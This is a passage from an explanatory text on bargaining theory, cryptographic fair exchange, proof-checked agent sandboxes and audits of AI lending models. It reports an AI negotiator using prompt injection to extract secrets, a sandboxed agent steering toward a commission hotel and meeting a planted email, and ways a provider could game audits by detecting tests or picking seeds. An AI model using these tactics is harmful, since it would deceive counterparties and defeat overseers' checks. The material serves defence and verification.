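B has the same incentive to report too low a ceiling. Kalyan Chatterjee and William Samuelson analysed this double auction in 1983, and for evenly spread limits they found an equilibrium in which both sides shade their reports along straight lines:

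A's report = 875 + ⅔ × (floor − 800)

B's report = 825 + ⅔ × (ceiling − 800)

With these formulas, A reports about $948 and B about $958, and they trade at about $953. A can't do better by reporting a different number. B's reports now range evenly from $825 to $1,025, and replacing $1,100 with $1,025 in the balance above gives $948 as A's best report.

The reports cross only if the true ceiling exceeds the true floor by at least $75, a quarter of the $300 range. B's client's ceiling is $90 above A's client's floor, so they still get their deal. If B's ceiling were $980, a deal worth $70 would fail even though both clients wanted it.

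The lost deals are the least valuable ones. Write the gap between ceiling and floor as a fraction x of the range. A gap of x occurs with density 1 − x, so the share of the possible gains that survives is

∫ x(1 − x) dx from ¼ to 1, divided by ∫ x(1 − x) dx from 0 to 1 = (9/64) / (1/6) = 27/32,

or about 84%. In dollars, honest reports would produce an average gain of $50 per meeting, counting the meetings where no deal is possible, and strategic reports produce about $42. Seven in sixteen of the worthwhile deals fail.

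#### The Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem

A better rule cannot recover the whole loss. In 1983, Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite studied a buyer and a seller whose limits are independent and can fall anywhere in two overlapping ranges. They proved that no rule can make the two trade whenever the buyer's ceiling exceeds the seller's floor, and only then, unless an outsider adds money or someone expects to lose by taking part. The theorem covers long conversations as well as sealed reports, because an arbiter could take sealed reports from the agents and play out the conversation for them.

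In the example, a B whose ceiling is $1,000 could copy whatever a B with a ceiling of $999 does, and its client would gain an extra dollar each time a deal went through. The client's expected gain must therefore be higher by about a dollar times the chance of a deal. If every worthwhile deal happens, that chance rises evenly from zero at a ceiling of $800 to one at $1,100. Adding up these one-dollar differences and averaging over all ceilings gives B's client an expected gain of at least $50 per meeting. The same reasoning gives A's client at least $50. But the deals produce an average of only $50 per meeting for both clients together, so an outsider would have to supply at least the other $50.

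Under one rule with such a subsidy, B's client pays the floor that A reports, and A's client receives the ceiling that B reports. Neither agent's report affects its own client's price, so neither has a reason to lie. In the example, B's client would pay $910, A's client would receive $1,000, and the arbiter would lose $90.

#### Rules that reward honesty

Myerson and Satterthwaite also showed that, for evenly spread limits, no unsubsidised rule does better than 84%. The arbiter can also reach 84% with honest reports if it does the shading itself. It asks both agents for their true limits, applies the two formulas, and, if the results cross, sets the price halfway between them. Each agent then does best by reporting its true limit if it expects the other to do the same.

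This has two weaknesses. The formulas depend on the right range, so an agent that believes the other's limit is outside that range may again gain by lying. The arbiter also has to refuse deals it knows are worthwhile. If the agents could resume haggling after a refusal, they would adjust the limits they report in anticipation.

A fixed price avoids both. Someone names $950 before the agents report, and each agent accepts or declines. Lying can't change the price, so each agent should answer honestly no matter what it believes about the other. In the example, this keeps 75% of the possible gains, and A's and B's clients trade at $950. If nobody knows a sensible price, the agents can use their shared coin to draw one between $800 and $1,100, but this keeps only half the possible gains on average. A's and B's clients would have a 30% chance of a deal, because the price must fall within the $90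 between their limits.

### Who gets to see the limits

The simplest way to apply any of these rules is to run a short program on a computer owned by someone both agents trust, such as the warehouse. The operator of that computer can read both limits, and could pass B's ceiling to A before A reports. The agents can prevent this by exchanging commitments to their reports before either reveals its report to the operator. They can't prevent the operator from keeping the figures and selling them before the next negotiation.

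*Secure computation* removes the operator. A standard method for two parties, which Andrew Yao devised in the 1980s, works on an encrypted copy of the rule:

1. The agents write the rule as a circuit of simple gates that act on the bits of both reports.
2. A picks two random keys for every wire in the circuit, one to stand for 0 and one for 1. For each gate, A encrypts the correct output key under each of the four possible pairs of input keys, and shuffles the four results.
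3. A sends B the encrypted gates and the keys for the bits of its own report. The keys look random, so B can't tell which bits they stand for.
4. B collects the keys for its own bits by oblivious transfer, so A doesn't find out which ones B took.
5. B now has one key for every input wire, which lets it decrypt exactly one entry in each gate. It works through the circuit to the final keys, and A has told it what those mean.

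If the agents report whole dollars above $800, each report fits in nine bits. Comparing and averaging the reports takes a few dozen gates, and with current methods each gate takes at most 32 bytes, so the encrypted circuit is about a kilobyte. Protecting B in case A encrypts the wrong rule takes more data. For example, A can prepare many encrypted circuits and let B open a random selection to inspect.

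The agents can still work out each other's limits from the result. Suppose they split the difference between their reports. If A reported $910 and the price is $955, A can calculate that B reported 2 × $955 − $910 = $1,000. When they reach a deal this way, secure computation hides their reports only from outsiders. If they don't reach a deal, each learns only that A's reported minimum was above B's reported maximum. If they instead agree to trade at a fixed price of $950, A learns only that B's ceiling is at least $950.

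A could exploit this by reporting $800, working out B's figure from the resulting price and then refusing to sign. The agents should therefore bind themselves to the result before they compute it, and each should make only one report per deal.

A circuit also needs numerical inputs, but clients often have limits that nobody has put into numbers. B's client might accept delivery a day late in return for a discount, or refuse a particular driver. The agents could describe such wishes in confidence to a language model inside an attested processor, which would propose terms and then erase what it read. Even sound attestation would not show that the model treats both sides alike, and either agent could word its submission to sway the model.

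| Method | Who can see the limits | Cost | What the agents must trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coded arbiter | The operator | Almost nothing | The operator, to run the agreed rule and keep the figures to itself |
| Secure computation | Nobody, apart from what the result reveals | About a kilobyte for a simple rule, and more to stop a dishonest A | The encryption |
| Language model in attested hardware | Anyone who has broken into the hardware | Running a model on a special processor | The manufacturer, the host and the model's judgement |

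### Exchanging signatures

Once the agents have a price, each needs the other's signature on the contract. As with the warehouse slot, neither wants to sign first, because the other could then hold out for a better deal.

The two agents cannot fully solve this by exchanging messages only with each other. At some point, one of them becomes the first to hold a contract that a court would enforce. Suppose a message from A gives B that contract. Sending the message gives A nothing, so A still has no enforceable contract, and B can stop replying. The agents could use random choices to hide which message is decisive, as in the hidden-round coin flip, but some risk remains.

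They could instead release their signatures one bit at a time, so that neither is ever more than one bit ahead. This protects them only if their computers are similarly fast. Suppose A can test 10^12 possible endings per second and B can test 10^9. If A stops when each side still lacks 40 bits, A can find the rest of B's signature in about a second, while B needs about 18 minutes to find the rest of A's. If A stops when each side lacks 60 bits, A needs about two weeks and B more than 36 years.

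A third party can solve the problem without taking part in every deal. In *optimistic* fair exchange, a notary publishes an encryption key, and the agents contact the notary only if something goes wrong.

1. A signs the contract, encrypts the signature with the notary's key and sends it to B. A zero-knowledge proof shows B that the encrypted message contains A's valid signature on that exact text.
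2. B checks the proof and sends its own signature openly.
3. A sends its signature openly, and the notary never hears of the deal.

If A goes silent after step 2, B sends the notary A's encrypted signature and its own. The notary decrypts A's signature for B and forwards B's to A, so both have the contract.

If B goes silent after step 1, A can ask the notary to cancel the deal. Otherwise B could keep the encrypted signature and take up the deal only if haulage prices rose. The notary acts on whichever agent's request arrives first. Each agent needs a connection to the notary that the other can't block for long.

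The notary could cheat by secretly decrypting A's signature for B. But if it had already sent A a signed cancellation, A could show the cancellation when B tried to enforce the contract, and everyone would see that the notary had cheated.

### Paying for the work

A notary can decrypt a signature but can't supply a truckload of furniture, so when one side provides work or goods, the agents usually need *escrow*, in which a third party holds the money until that side delivers. B's client pays $953 into escrow. The money goes to A's client once the furniture is delivered, or back to B's client if it isn't delivered by a deadline. Someone still has to decide whether the delivery took place, because B could falsely deny it to recover the money and A could falsely claim it to get paid.

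In *Proof-Carrying Contracts*, Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi (2026) propose a system that holds the escrow and checks every action the hired agent takes. In their example, a family's agent hires a travel agency's agent to arrange a three-night trip and a visa. Throughout, the agency's agent may commit at most €2,000 including fees, send the passport only to the consulate, and book only hotels with a recorded rating of at least 7 out of 10. A language model with a fixed prompt gives the ratings, and both sides agree in advance to accept them.

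The agency's €300 fee is held in escrow. The agency gets it once the agent has confirmed bookings for all three nights and the consulate has granted the visa. The family gets it back if the consulate refuses the visa or 30 days pass.

The agency's agent works inside a sandbox called the Airlock, which keeps the passport and the fee and carries out the agent's requests to outside services. With each request, the agent must supply a formal proof that the action can't break the conditions. The Airlock writes the statement to be proved, and a small program checks the proof step by step. Checking is easy, and the untrusted agent does the work of finding the proof, which can be hard.

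To write the statement, let v be what the agent can see and let C(s) mean that situation s satisfies the conditions. Let D(s, s′) mean that the requested action could lead from s to s′, including situations that arise while the action is under way. The agent must prove that for every situation s that looks like v and satisfies C,

if D(s, s′), then C(s′), for every s′.

The agent must also prove that at least one such s′ exists. Without that requirement, any action missing from the description D would pass automatically. The situation can change while the agent works on its proof, so the proof must also cover a stated number of steps that the Airlock takes in the meantime.

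In an illustrative session, the agency's agent first tries to book Hotel Belvedere, which pays the agency a commission. The hotel has no rating, so no valid proof exists and the Airlock rejects the booking. The agent asks for a rating twice and gets 5 both times, because the Airlock records the first verdict. It then gets an 8 for Hotel Aurora and books a night there for €900. After that, it could prove that a further booking was safe only if it cost no more than €1,100.

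Next, the agent downloads an email that tells it to send the passport to a fake visa office. The Airlock rejects the request because the address isn't the consulate's, so it doesn't need to detect the trick. It also rejects the agent's first claim for the fee because the visa is still pending. After the consulate grants the visa, the agent proves that the work is complete, and the Airlock pays the agency without giving the family a chance to veto the payment.

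#### What the guarantee rests on

The main theorem guarantees that the conditions hold throughout the contract, whatever the agent does. The Airlock pays the fee only if the agreed goal holds when payment begins. If the contract has a deadline, the Airlock starts either payment or termination by then. The theorem does not guarantee that the family gets its trip, because the agent may never find the proofs it needs, and a bank may fail to complete a transfer.

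None of the theorem's seven assumptions requires the agent to behave well. The proof checker must accept only valid proofs, the Airlock must run as designed, and its automatic steps must respect the contract. The agent must have no way to act on the outside world except through the Airlock. The descriptions of the tools must cover everything that could happen, the Airlock's records must match the facts, and the written conditions must capture what the parties want.

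That last assumption is easy to get wrong. Ciliberto and colleagues give the example of a contract that requires a flight and a hotel but doesn't require their dates or destinations to match. A hotel could also word its description to win a high rating from the model. If the agent runs on an outside company's model, that company receives everything the agent sees.

The parties check by remote attestation that the Airlock is running the agreed software. Ciliberto and colleagues argue that anyone may therefore host it, but the recent hardware attacks make that doubtful. An agency that hosts the Airlock could forge the attestation and take whatever the Airlock holds. A €300 fee may not justify buying the equipment for this attack, but one machine could hold many families' deposits and passports.

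Ciliberto and colleagues verified their proofs in Lean, a program that checks mathematical arguments. They leave practical questions for later work, including how often agents find proofs in time and whether people can write contracts that capture what they mean. Their construction covers one agent under one contract, so it could supervise A's delivery, but B would need a separate arrangement for any work it owed in return.

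For the delivery, the contract might release the $953 when the receiving dock signs a receipt before 6 p.m. A could then prove that the dock had signed. But if the load arrived damaged and a careless clerk signed anyway, A's client would still get paid. To guard against this, the agents could name a model in advance to judge photographs of the load.

#### Making cooperation the safe choice

Sometimes the agents agree on the best outcome but each fears that the other won't do its part. Suppose A's and B's clients can each send a truck on a joint long-distance run that earns each client $400. A client that sends its truck alone earns nothing, and one that takes a local job earns $300 for certain. Each agent should join the run only if it is at least 75% sure that the other will. Game theorists call this a Stag Hunt.

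In *Lean-Verified Handshake*, Ondras uses Lean to verify a program that all the agents go through in such games. Each agent makes a binding declaration of whether it will cooperate. Ondras proves that declaring cooperation never leaves an agent worse off than refusing, and sometimes leaves it better off. For example, suppose the program sends both trucks on the joint run if both agents declare cooperation, and otherwise gives both the local job. An agent that declares cooperation then earns $400 if the other agent does too and $300 if not, while an agent that refuses always earns $300.

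The proof covers any number of agents. It relies on a trusted source that reports truthfully, and Ondras only outlines how attested hardware might provide one. The program also can't set the price of a delivery, because no single price is best for both A and B.

### What happens when models bargain

So far, A and B have used agreed rules, but commercial agents today mostly haggle in ordinary language. Project Deal, a market Anthropic ran for its staff, shows how much the choice of model can matter. The company gave 69 employees a $100 budget each, and Claude interviewed them about what they wanted to buy and sell. Their agents then traded without consulting them.

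Anthropic ran the market four times in parallel. Only one version's deals counted. It used Claude Opus 4.5 for everyone and produced 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total. In two of the others, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, without knowing it.

Opus did better than Haiku as both seller and buyer. Across the 161 items that sold in at least two versions, Anthropic estimated that Opus sellers got $2.68 more for the same item and Opus buyers paid $2.45 less, when the median price was only $12. In one case, a broken folding bike sold to the same buyer for $65 when Opus represented the seller and $38 when Haiku did. People also completed about two more deals on average when Opus represented them.

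Despite the gap, participants rated the deals about equally fair, with averages of 4.05 for Opus agents and 4.06 for Haiku agents, where 4 meant fair to both sides. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one of the mixed versions and Haiku in the other, 17 ranked the Opus version higher after seeing the results of both, and 11 ranked the Haiku version higher. A split at least that uneven would occur about a third of the time even if nobody had a real preference. The participants were volunteers from one company trading with colleagues for small sums, so the gaps may be larger or smaller elsewhere.

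Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* reports a similar result from a separate study of retail price negotiations. Buyers with weaker agents paid around 2% more than when the two sides' agents were equally capable, which is about $19 on a $955 delivery. The agents also did not always keep to the limits their users set. A spending condition like the one in the travel contract would stop an agent from exceeding its client's ceiling, but it wouldn't prevent the extra $19 charge, because a program that enforces only the clients' limits accepts any price between $910 and $1,000, even a lopsided one.

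*Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025), a paper on a competition between AI negotiators, reports that an agent's warmth and dominance also influenced the results, as they do when people negotiate. Michelle Vaccaro of Harvard Business School ran the competition, which included more than 180,000 negotiations over employment and rental contracts, among other things, according to NDTV Profit. One agent tried to extract confidential information from its opponent by prompt injection, hiding instructions in a message in the hope that the other model would obey them. The paper calls for better defences against such attacks.

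If A and B send an arbiter only numbers, neither charm nor hidden instructions can change the price, but the agents lose the chance to discover that, say, a later delivery would suit both clients. Under the split-the-difference rule, a weak agent can also still lose to a strong one. If B naively reports its true ceiling of $1,000 and A works out its best report, B keeps $13 of the $90. B would keep about $47 if it understated its ceiling and both agents followed the equilibrium. A fixed price removes the strong agent's advantage, because a naive agent's honest answer is also its best one. But somebody has to choose that price, and moving it from $950 to $990 would shift $40 from B's client to A's without giving either a reason to refuse.

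Tougher instructions may not make up for a weak model. In Project Deal, aggressive instructions had no statistically significant effect on prices once Anthropic accounted for sellers' higher asking prices. Anthropic's later *Project Swap* (2026) tested trades of books that employees in six offices wanted to give away. It reran each office's trading dozens of times with different models and instructions, and again found that the model mattered more than the instructions.

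Instructions made some difference in the book test, though. Agents told to be ruthless did slightly better, while more cooperative ones sometimes accepted a book their person liked less so that everyone would get one, according to the Financial Times report relayed by NDTV Profit. Not every client may want its agent to make that sacrifice. Anthropic has asked law firms how lawyers serve their clients while respecting fair outcomes. It is considering "negotiating norms" for its agents and how often they should ask the client for guidance.

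The book test also showed how little an agent may know about its own client. Each person talked to Claude for about five minutes and separately ranked ten books. The agent's ranking matched the person's on 61% of the pairs of books, or about 27 of 45, where guessing would get half. Anthropic concluded that the market fell short mainly because the agents lacked information about their clients, not because they traded badly. A truck owner who spends five minutes briefing A might not mention that the spare truck is due for an inspection that afternoon. A would then report too low a floor, and even an arbiter that rewarded honesty would set the price too low.

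## Choosing at random what to check in an audit

Suppose agent A decides loan applications for a lender that has promised to follow a written policy, and agent B audits A for a regulator. A handled 100,000 applications last year, and B can't see the model that decided them. Comparing one decision with the policy takes B ten minutes, so checking them all would take over 16,000 hours. Checking 300 takes 50 hours, and that can be enough if neither agent can influence which 300 are checked.

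If A could predict the sample, it could correct those 300 files and leave the rest alone. B shouldn't choose the sample either, because it could be bribed to pick files it knows to be clean. If B were hostile, it could pick only files that drew complaints, which would reveal little about the others, or use the audit to read particular borrowers' files.

### Committing to 100,000 records at once

A *hash tree* lets A commit to all its records with a single hash. A adds a nonce to each record, hashes each record with its nonce, then hashes the results in pairs until one hash, the *root*, remains. With four records, the first round gives h₁ to h₄, the second gives h₁₂ and h₃₄, and the third gives the root. To open record 3, A sends the record, its nonce, h₄ and h₁₂. B recomputes h₃, h₃₄ and the root. If this root matches the one A committed to, A hasn't changed the record since committing. With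 100,000 records, A sends 17 hashes with each record it opens, which take up 544 bytes at 32 bytes per hash.

The audit then runs as follows.

1. A numbers its records, builds the tree, and sends B the signed root and the number of records.
2. The agents then produce a shared random string by committing and revealing, with A committing first. The hash of this string and the root is the seed.
3. Both agents hash the seed with 1, 2, 3 and so on, and turn each hash into a record number by the remainder method. They skip repeats and stop at 300.
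4. A opens those 300 records. B checks each one against the root and the lending policy.

A sees the sample first, so the agents should agree that A fails the audit if it quits. They should also count any record that A can't open as bad. Otherwise, A could open the clean records and claim to have lost the rest. A future beacon value could replace the shared string, provided A sends the root before the beacon publishes that value.

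### What 300 checks can find

If 1% of the records are bad, one random check misses them with probability 0.99, and 300 checks all miss them with probability 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%. B therefore has about a 95% chance of finding at least one. In general, if a share p of the records is bad, n checks find at least one with probability

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

For a given share of bad records, the total number of records hardly affects the chance of catching a bad one, unless the sample is a large part of the total. If ten of only 1,000 records were bad, 300 random checks would catch at least one of the ten about 97% of the time.

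| Share of bad records | Chance that 300 checks find one | Checks needed for 95% | Checks needed for 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | over 99.99% | 59 | 90 |
| 1% | 95% | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 26% | 2,995 | 4,603 |

If all 300 records are good, B can be 95% confident that no more than about 1% of the whole set is bad. One bad record doesn't prove that A cheated. An honest A that makes a mistake in one decision out of 1,000 would have at least one mistake in 26% of such samples. If B fails A only for two or more bad records, this honest A fails about 4% of the time, but B's chance of failing an A with 1% bad records drops from 95% to 80%. The agents should agree before the draw on how many bad records will make A fail.

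### When the seed comes too early

If A learns the seed before it sends the root, it can work out the 300 numbers to be checked, give those numbers to clean records and put all 1,000 bad records elsewhere. Every opening then passes, and B's chance of catching A falls from 95% to zero. Only the times when the root and the seed appeared can reveal the problem, so an outsider, such as the mailbox in the slot example, should record them.

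Computing the seed from the root alone causes a similar problem, even though the root comes first. A can change one nonce, compute the 18 hashes that this affects, and look at the new sample. About one sample in 20 misses every bad record, so A needs about 20 tries on average, which take a fraction of a second. Including the shared string prevents this.

The auditor can exploit timing too. *ZK-SR117* (Uddin, Orpita and colleagues, 2026), a proposed method for auditing US banks' lending models, takes the seed from a public beacon so that an examiner can't choose it. Uddin and colleagues point out that an examiner who controls the timing could still wait for a convenient value. If A told a corrupt examiner where its bad records were, and the beacon published every three seconds, the examiner would wait only about a minute on average for a sample that misses them all. Uddin and colleagues propose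 publishing the examination times in advance, but they haven't implemented this, and their tests used a fixed seed.

### Records that never enter the tree

A can also leave the 1,000 bad loans out of the tree. The remaining 99,000 records are clean, so A passes with any seed. Uddin and colleagues found this gap in their own design, which drew the sample from a pool of records that the bank had never committed to. They suggest that banks commit to the whole pool when they submit their compulsory regulatory filings, before the seed exists. That stops a bank from removing records later, but the filing still has to be complete.

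B therefore needs a list that A doesn't control. *OATH* (Franzese, Shamsabadi and Haddadi, 2024) gets one from the customers. Each customer sends A a signed application, and A returns a signed decision. The customer then hashes the application, the decision and the random bits that the model used, and sends the hash to B. The exchange takes about a quarter of a second. B then has one hash for every decision, and A has to account for all of them.

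This works only if customers send their hashes and A can't invent customers. If A added 100,000 fictitious applicants with perfect files, the share of bad records would fall from 1% to 0.5%, and 300 checks would find a bad record only 78% of the time. Franzese and colleagues assume that somebody has verified the customers' identities and that nobody colludes.

If customers won't take part, B can draw a second sample from outside records, such as a credit bureau's list of people whose credit the lender checked. B asks A to open the file of each person drawn. If A left out 1% of the people on the list, 300 draws again give B a 95% chance of noticing.

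### Proving that a hidden model is fair

Some promises concern the model as a whole. The lender may have promised to approve men and women at similar rates, a measure of group fairness called *demographic parity*. For two groups a and b, and an agreed limit θ, it requires

|P(approved | a) − P(approved | b)| ≤ θ.

If the model approves 60% of men and 52% of women, the gap of 8 percentage points would exceed a limit of 5.

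A can prove that its model meets the limit without showing the model to B. It commits to the model's parameters and to a set of test applicants. For each applicant, it gives a zero-knowledge proof that the committed model produces a hidden decision. It then proves that the approval rates calculated from the hidden decisions are within the limit.

This takes little computing time for simple models. Franzese and colleagues took 157 seconds on a laptop to certify a logistic regression, a formula that weighs each applicant's features, on data from 45,222 people. Uddin and colleagues used the same kind of model, with four features, on 32,768 real mortgage applications. They split these into 32 batches and proved each in under four seconds, or about two minutes in total. The gap they proved was within 0.3 percentage points of the gap in the full set of test data.

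*FairZK* (2025) handles much larger models. It proves a limit on a model's unfairness from the model's parameters and summary figures about the applicants, without running the model on each applicant. A proof for a model with 47 million parameters took 343 seconds.

*FairProof* (2024) certifies a different property, *individual fairness*, meaning that the model treats similar applicants similarly. Certification takes about 1.17 minutes per applicant on a standard set of German credit data. A model can have this property and still fail demographic parity, for example if it treats everyone with the same income alike but one group earns less.

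#### Choosing the test applicants

A model can pass an audit on the test applicants but fail on everyone else. Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues showed in *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026) that a provider who knows the test data in advance can certify over 99% accuracy for a model that is right less than 30% of the time on new data. The proofs are still valid because they cover only the test data. Luck and colleagues examined nine published schemes and found six at least partly vulnerable, often because the schemes allowed public test data or didn't specify when the provider sees the data.

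As with records, the remedy is for A to commit to the model first and for B to draw the test applicants afterwards. In ZkAudit, a system described in the survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), the provider similarly commits to its weights and training data before auditors ask their questions.

Luck and colleagues also calculated how many test cases an accuracy audit needs. Suppose the lender promises an error rate of at most t, and B passes the model if its error on n fresh cases is at most t + δ. The chance of failing a model that keeps the promise, and the chance of passing one whose true error exceeds t + 2δ, are each at most

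2e^(−2nδ²).

With 10,000 cases and δ = 0.02, this probability is less than one in 1,000. If the promised error rate is 5%, B passes models with up to 7% errors in the sample. A model with a true error rate above 9% then almost never passes. Halving δ takes four times as many cases. B also needs new cases for each audit if A sees the old ones.

### Whether the committed model gave the answers

Even a perfect fairness proof covers only the model that A committed to. A could certify a fair model and then use a more profitable one for real applicants. A could rule this out by proving separately that each decision came from the committed model, but Franzese and colleagues put the time for this at around nine minutes per answer for a reasonably large image-recognition network.

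OATH checks a sample instead. At the end of the period, A commits to all the decisions it gave customers and proves that the approval rates are within the limit. It then proves, for a random sample of the decisions, that the committed model made each one and that its record matches the hash the customer sent.

The sample contains the same number of people from each group, because A could otherwise hide cheating in a small group. Suppose women make up 2% of applicants, and A changes the decision for one woman in ten. That can shift the gap by 10 percentage points but affects only 0.2% of records, so B would catch it 45% of the time with 300 checks drawn at random from all applicants. With 150 checks in each group, B would almost certainly catch it.

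Franzese and colleagues prove that if cheating changes the measured gap by ε, then ν checks per group catch it with probability at least

1 − (1 − ε/2)^ν.

With 1,000 checks per group, a change of one percentage point goes undetected at most 0.7% of the time. The audit used 3,800 per group, which reduces this to about five in a billion. With that many checks, a change of a quarter of a point could still go undetected 0.9% of the time. The whole audit took about 83 minutes on a laptop with logistic regression. The auditor supplies the random order that determines the sample. If A doesn't trust B to choose the order randomly, A and B can derive it from a shared seed.

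### Recomputing a language model's answers

Zero-knowledge proofs are still far too slow for large language models. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a system that needs 2,646 seconds per token for a 7-billion-parameter model. At that rate, proving a 300-token loan letter would take about nine days. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) still describes such proofs as impractical for models with tens of billions of parameters.

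If B has a copy of the model, it can rerun A's work instead. But the software picks each token at random, so an honest rerun would normally produce a different letter. Fixing the seed of the random generator removes most of this difference.

In a common method, the software uses the seed to generate a random number for each possible token, adds it to the model's score for that token, and picks the token with the highest total. Suppose the model scores "approve" at 2.0 and "decline" at 1.5, and the seed gives 0.1 and 0.4. The totals are 2.1 and 1.9, so an honest A writes "approve". If A wrote "decline", B would find that its total was 0.2 below the highest.

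B can't always demand an exact match. Computers round numbers, and different chips or workloads add them in different orders, which changes the scores slightly. Karvonen and colleagues cite a test in which one model answered the same prompt 1,000 times, always choosing its top-scoring token, and produced 80 different texts. A tiny change can flip one token, and everything after it may then differ. B avoids this by running A's finished text through the model and checking each token given the tokens A wrote before it. Over 98% of tokens then match, and B averages the shortfalls over many tokens.

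The table gives results for the 30-billion-parameter model Qwen3-30B-A3B when the honest runs came from different types of hardware. The score measures how well the method separates altered runs from honest ones while falsely flagging at most 1% of honest runs. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1.

| What the provider changed | 100 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 3,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
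|---|---|---|---|---|
| Used a different seed | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Rounded the weights to 4 bits | 0.79 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Rounded the model's working memory to 8 bits | 0.54 | 0.72 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| Made choices slightly more random (temperature 1.1 instead of 1.0) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The method missed the last change completely in this test. When B used the same hardware and software as the provider, a few thousand tokens were enough to detect it.

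Some software now avoids the rounding problem. *LLM-42* (2026) reports that vLLM and SGLang, two widely used programs for running models, have adopted methods that make results repeatable. *EigenAI* (2026) uses exact repeatability to settle disputes by rerunning the model and checking whether the outputs match. Both sides must use the same type of hardware for this to work.

#### Who picks the seed

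A must not choose the seed. If the model would decline an applicant one time in ten, A could try about ten seeds, use one that gives "decline", and pass B's check. The application and the rest of the prompt must also be fixed before A learns the seed, because otherwise A could reword the prompt until it got the answer it wanted. In OATH, the customer and the provider flip coins together for each application, and the model uses the result as its random bits.

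A should also commit to the exact model version and settings. *Threshold Choice, Not Sample Size, Bounds Trustless Verification* (Alimoğlu, 2026) reports tests in which two honest reruns of the same question gave very different results because the software had picked up settings from the machine it ran on. Alimoğlu also notes that a provider can change a model's weights without changing the model's name.

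If the developer won't let B use the weights, B can only ask the provider for a rerun. But *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) notes that hosted models' outputs vary even at temperature zero, the setting that always picks the top-scoring token.

### Cheating where nobody checks

Cai and colleagues warn that a provider can save the genuine model for requests it recognises as tests. Karvonen and colleagues see the same risk with requests at temperature zero, which users of open models can already check without a seed. Drawing the sample from real decisions A has already committed to avoids this risk, because A has to decide before anyone knows which ones B will check.

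A can still probably avoid being caught if it cheats rarely. If it breaks the policy on only ten of 100,000 loans, 300 checks have a 3% chance of finding one. B can improve its odds if those loans are large. Suppose each is worth 100 times as much as an ordinary loan, so that together they make up about 1% of the money lent. If B draws 300 random dollars instead of random loans, and checks the loan each dollar belongs to, it again has about a 95% chance of finding at least one of the ten. The tree must include the loan amounts so that A can't change them after the draw.

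Rounding gives A another way to cheat. When two tokens have nearly equal totals, A can pick the one it prefers and blame the hardware. In Karvonen and colleagues' honest runs of Llama 3.1 8B, about one token in 1,000 fell short by more than 0.12 to 0.15. A single "decline" that falls short by 0.2 is therefore suspicious but doesn't prove cheating. B should check whether such near-ties repeatedly go against the same kind of applicant. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) gives a way to estimate how likely honest rounding is to produce each token under a given seed.

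A can also run the right model on the wrong facts. If it enters an applicant's income as $30,000 instead of $50,000, recomputing the decision from that input will give the same result. To catch this, B has to compare the input with something A can't alter, such as the signed application.

Finally, A can switch models as soon as an audit ends. The lender could instead have A send a new root every evening and use the shared seed to choose which past days B examines. A would then have to commit to each day's decisions without knowing whether B will check them.
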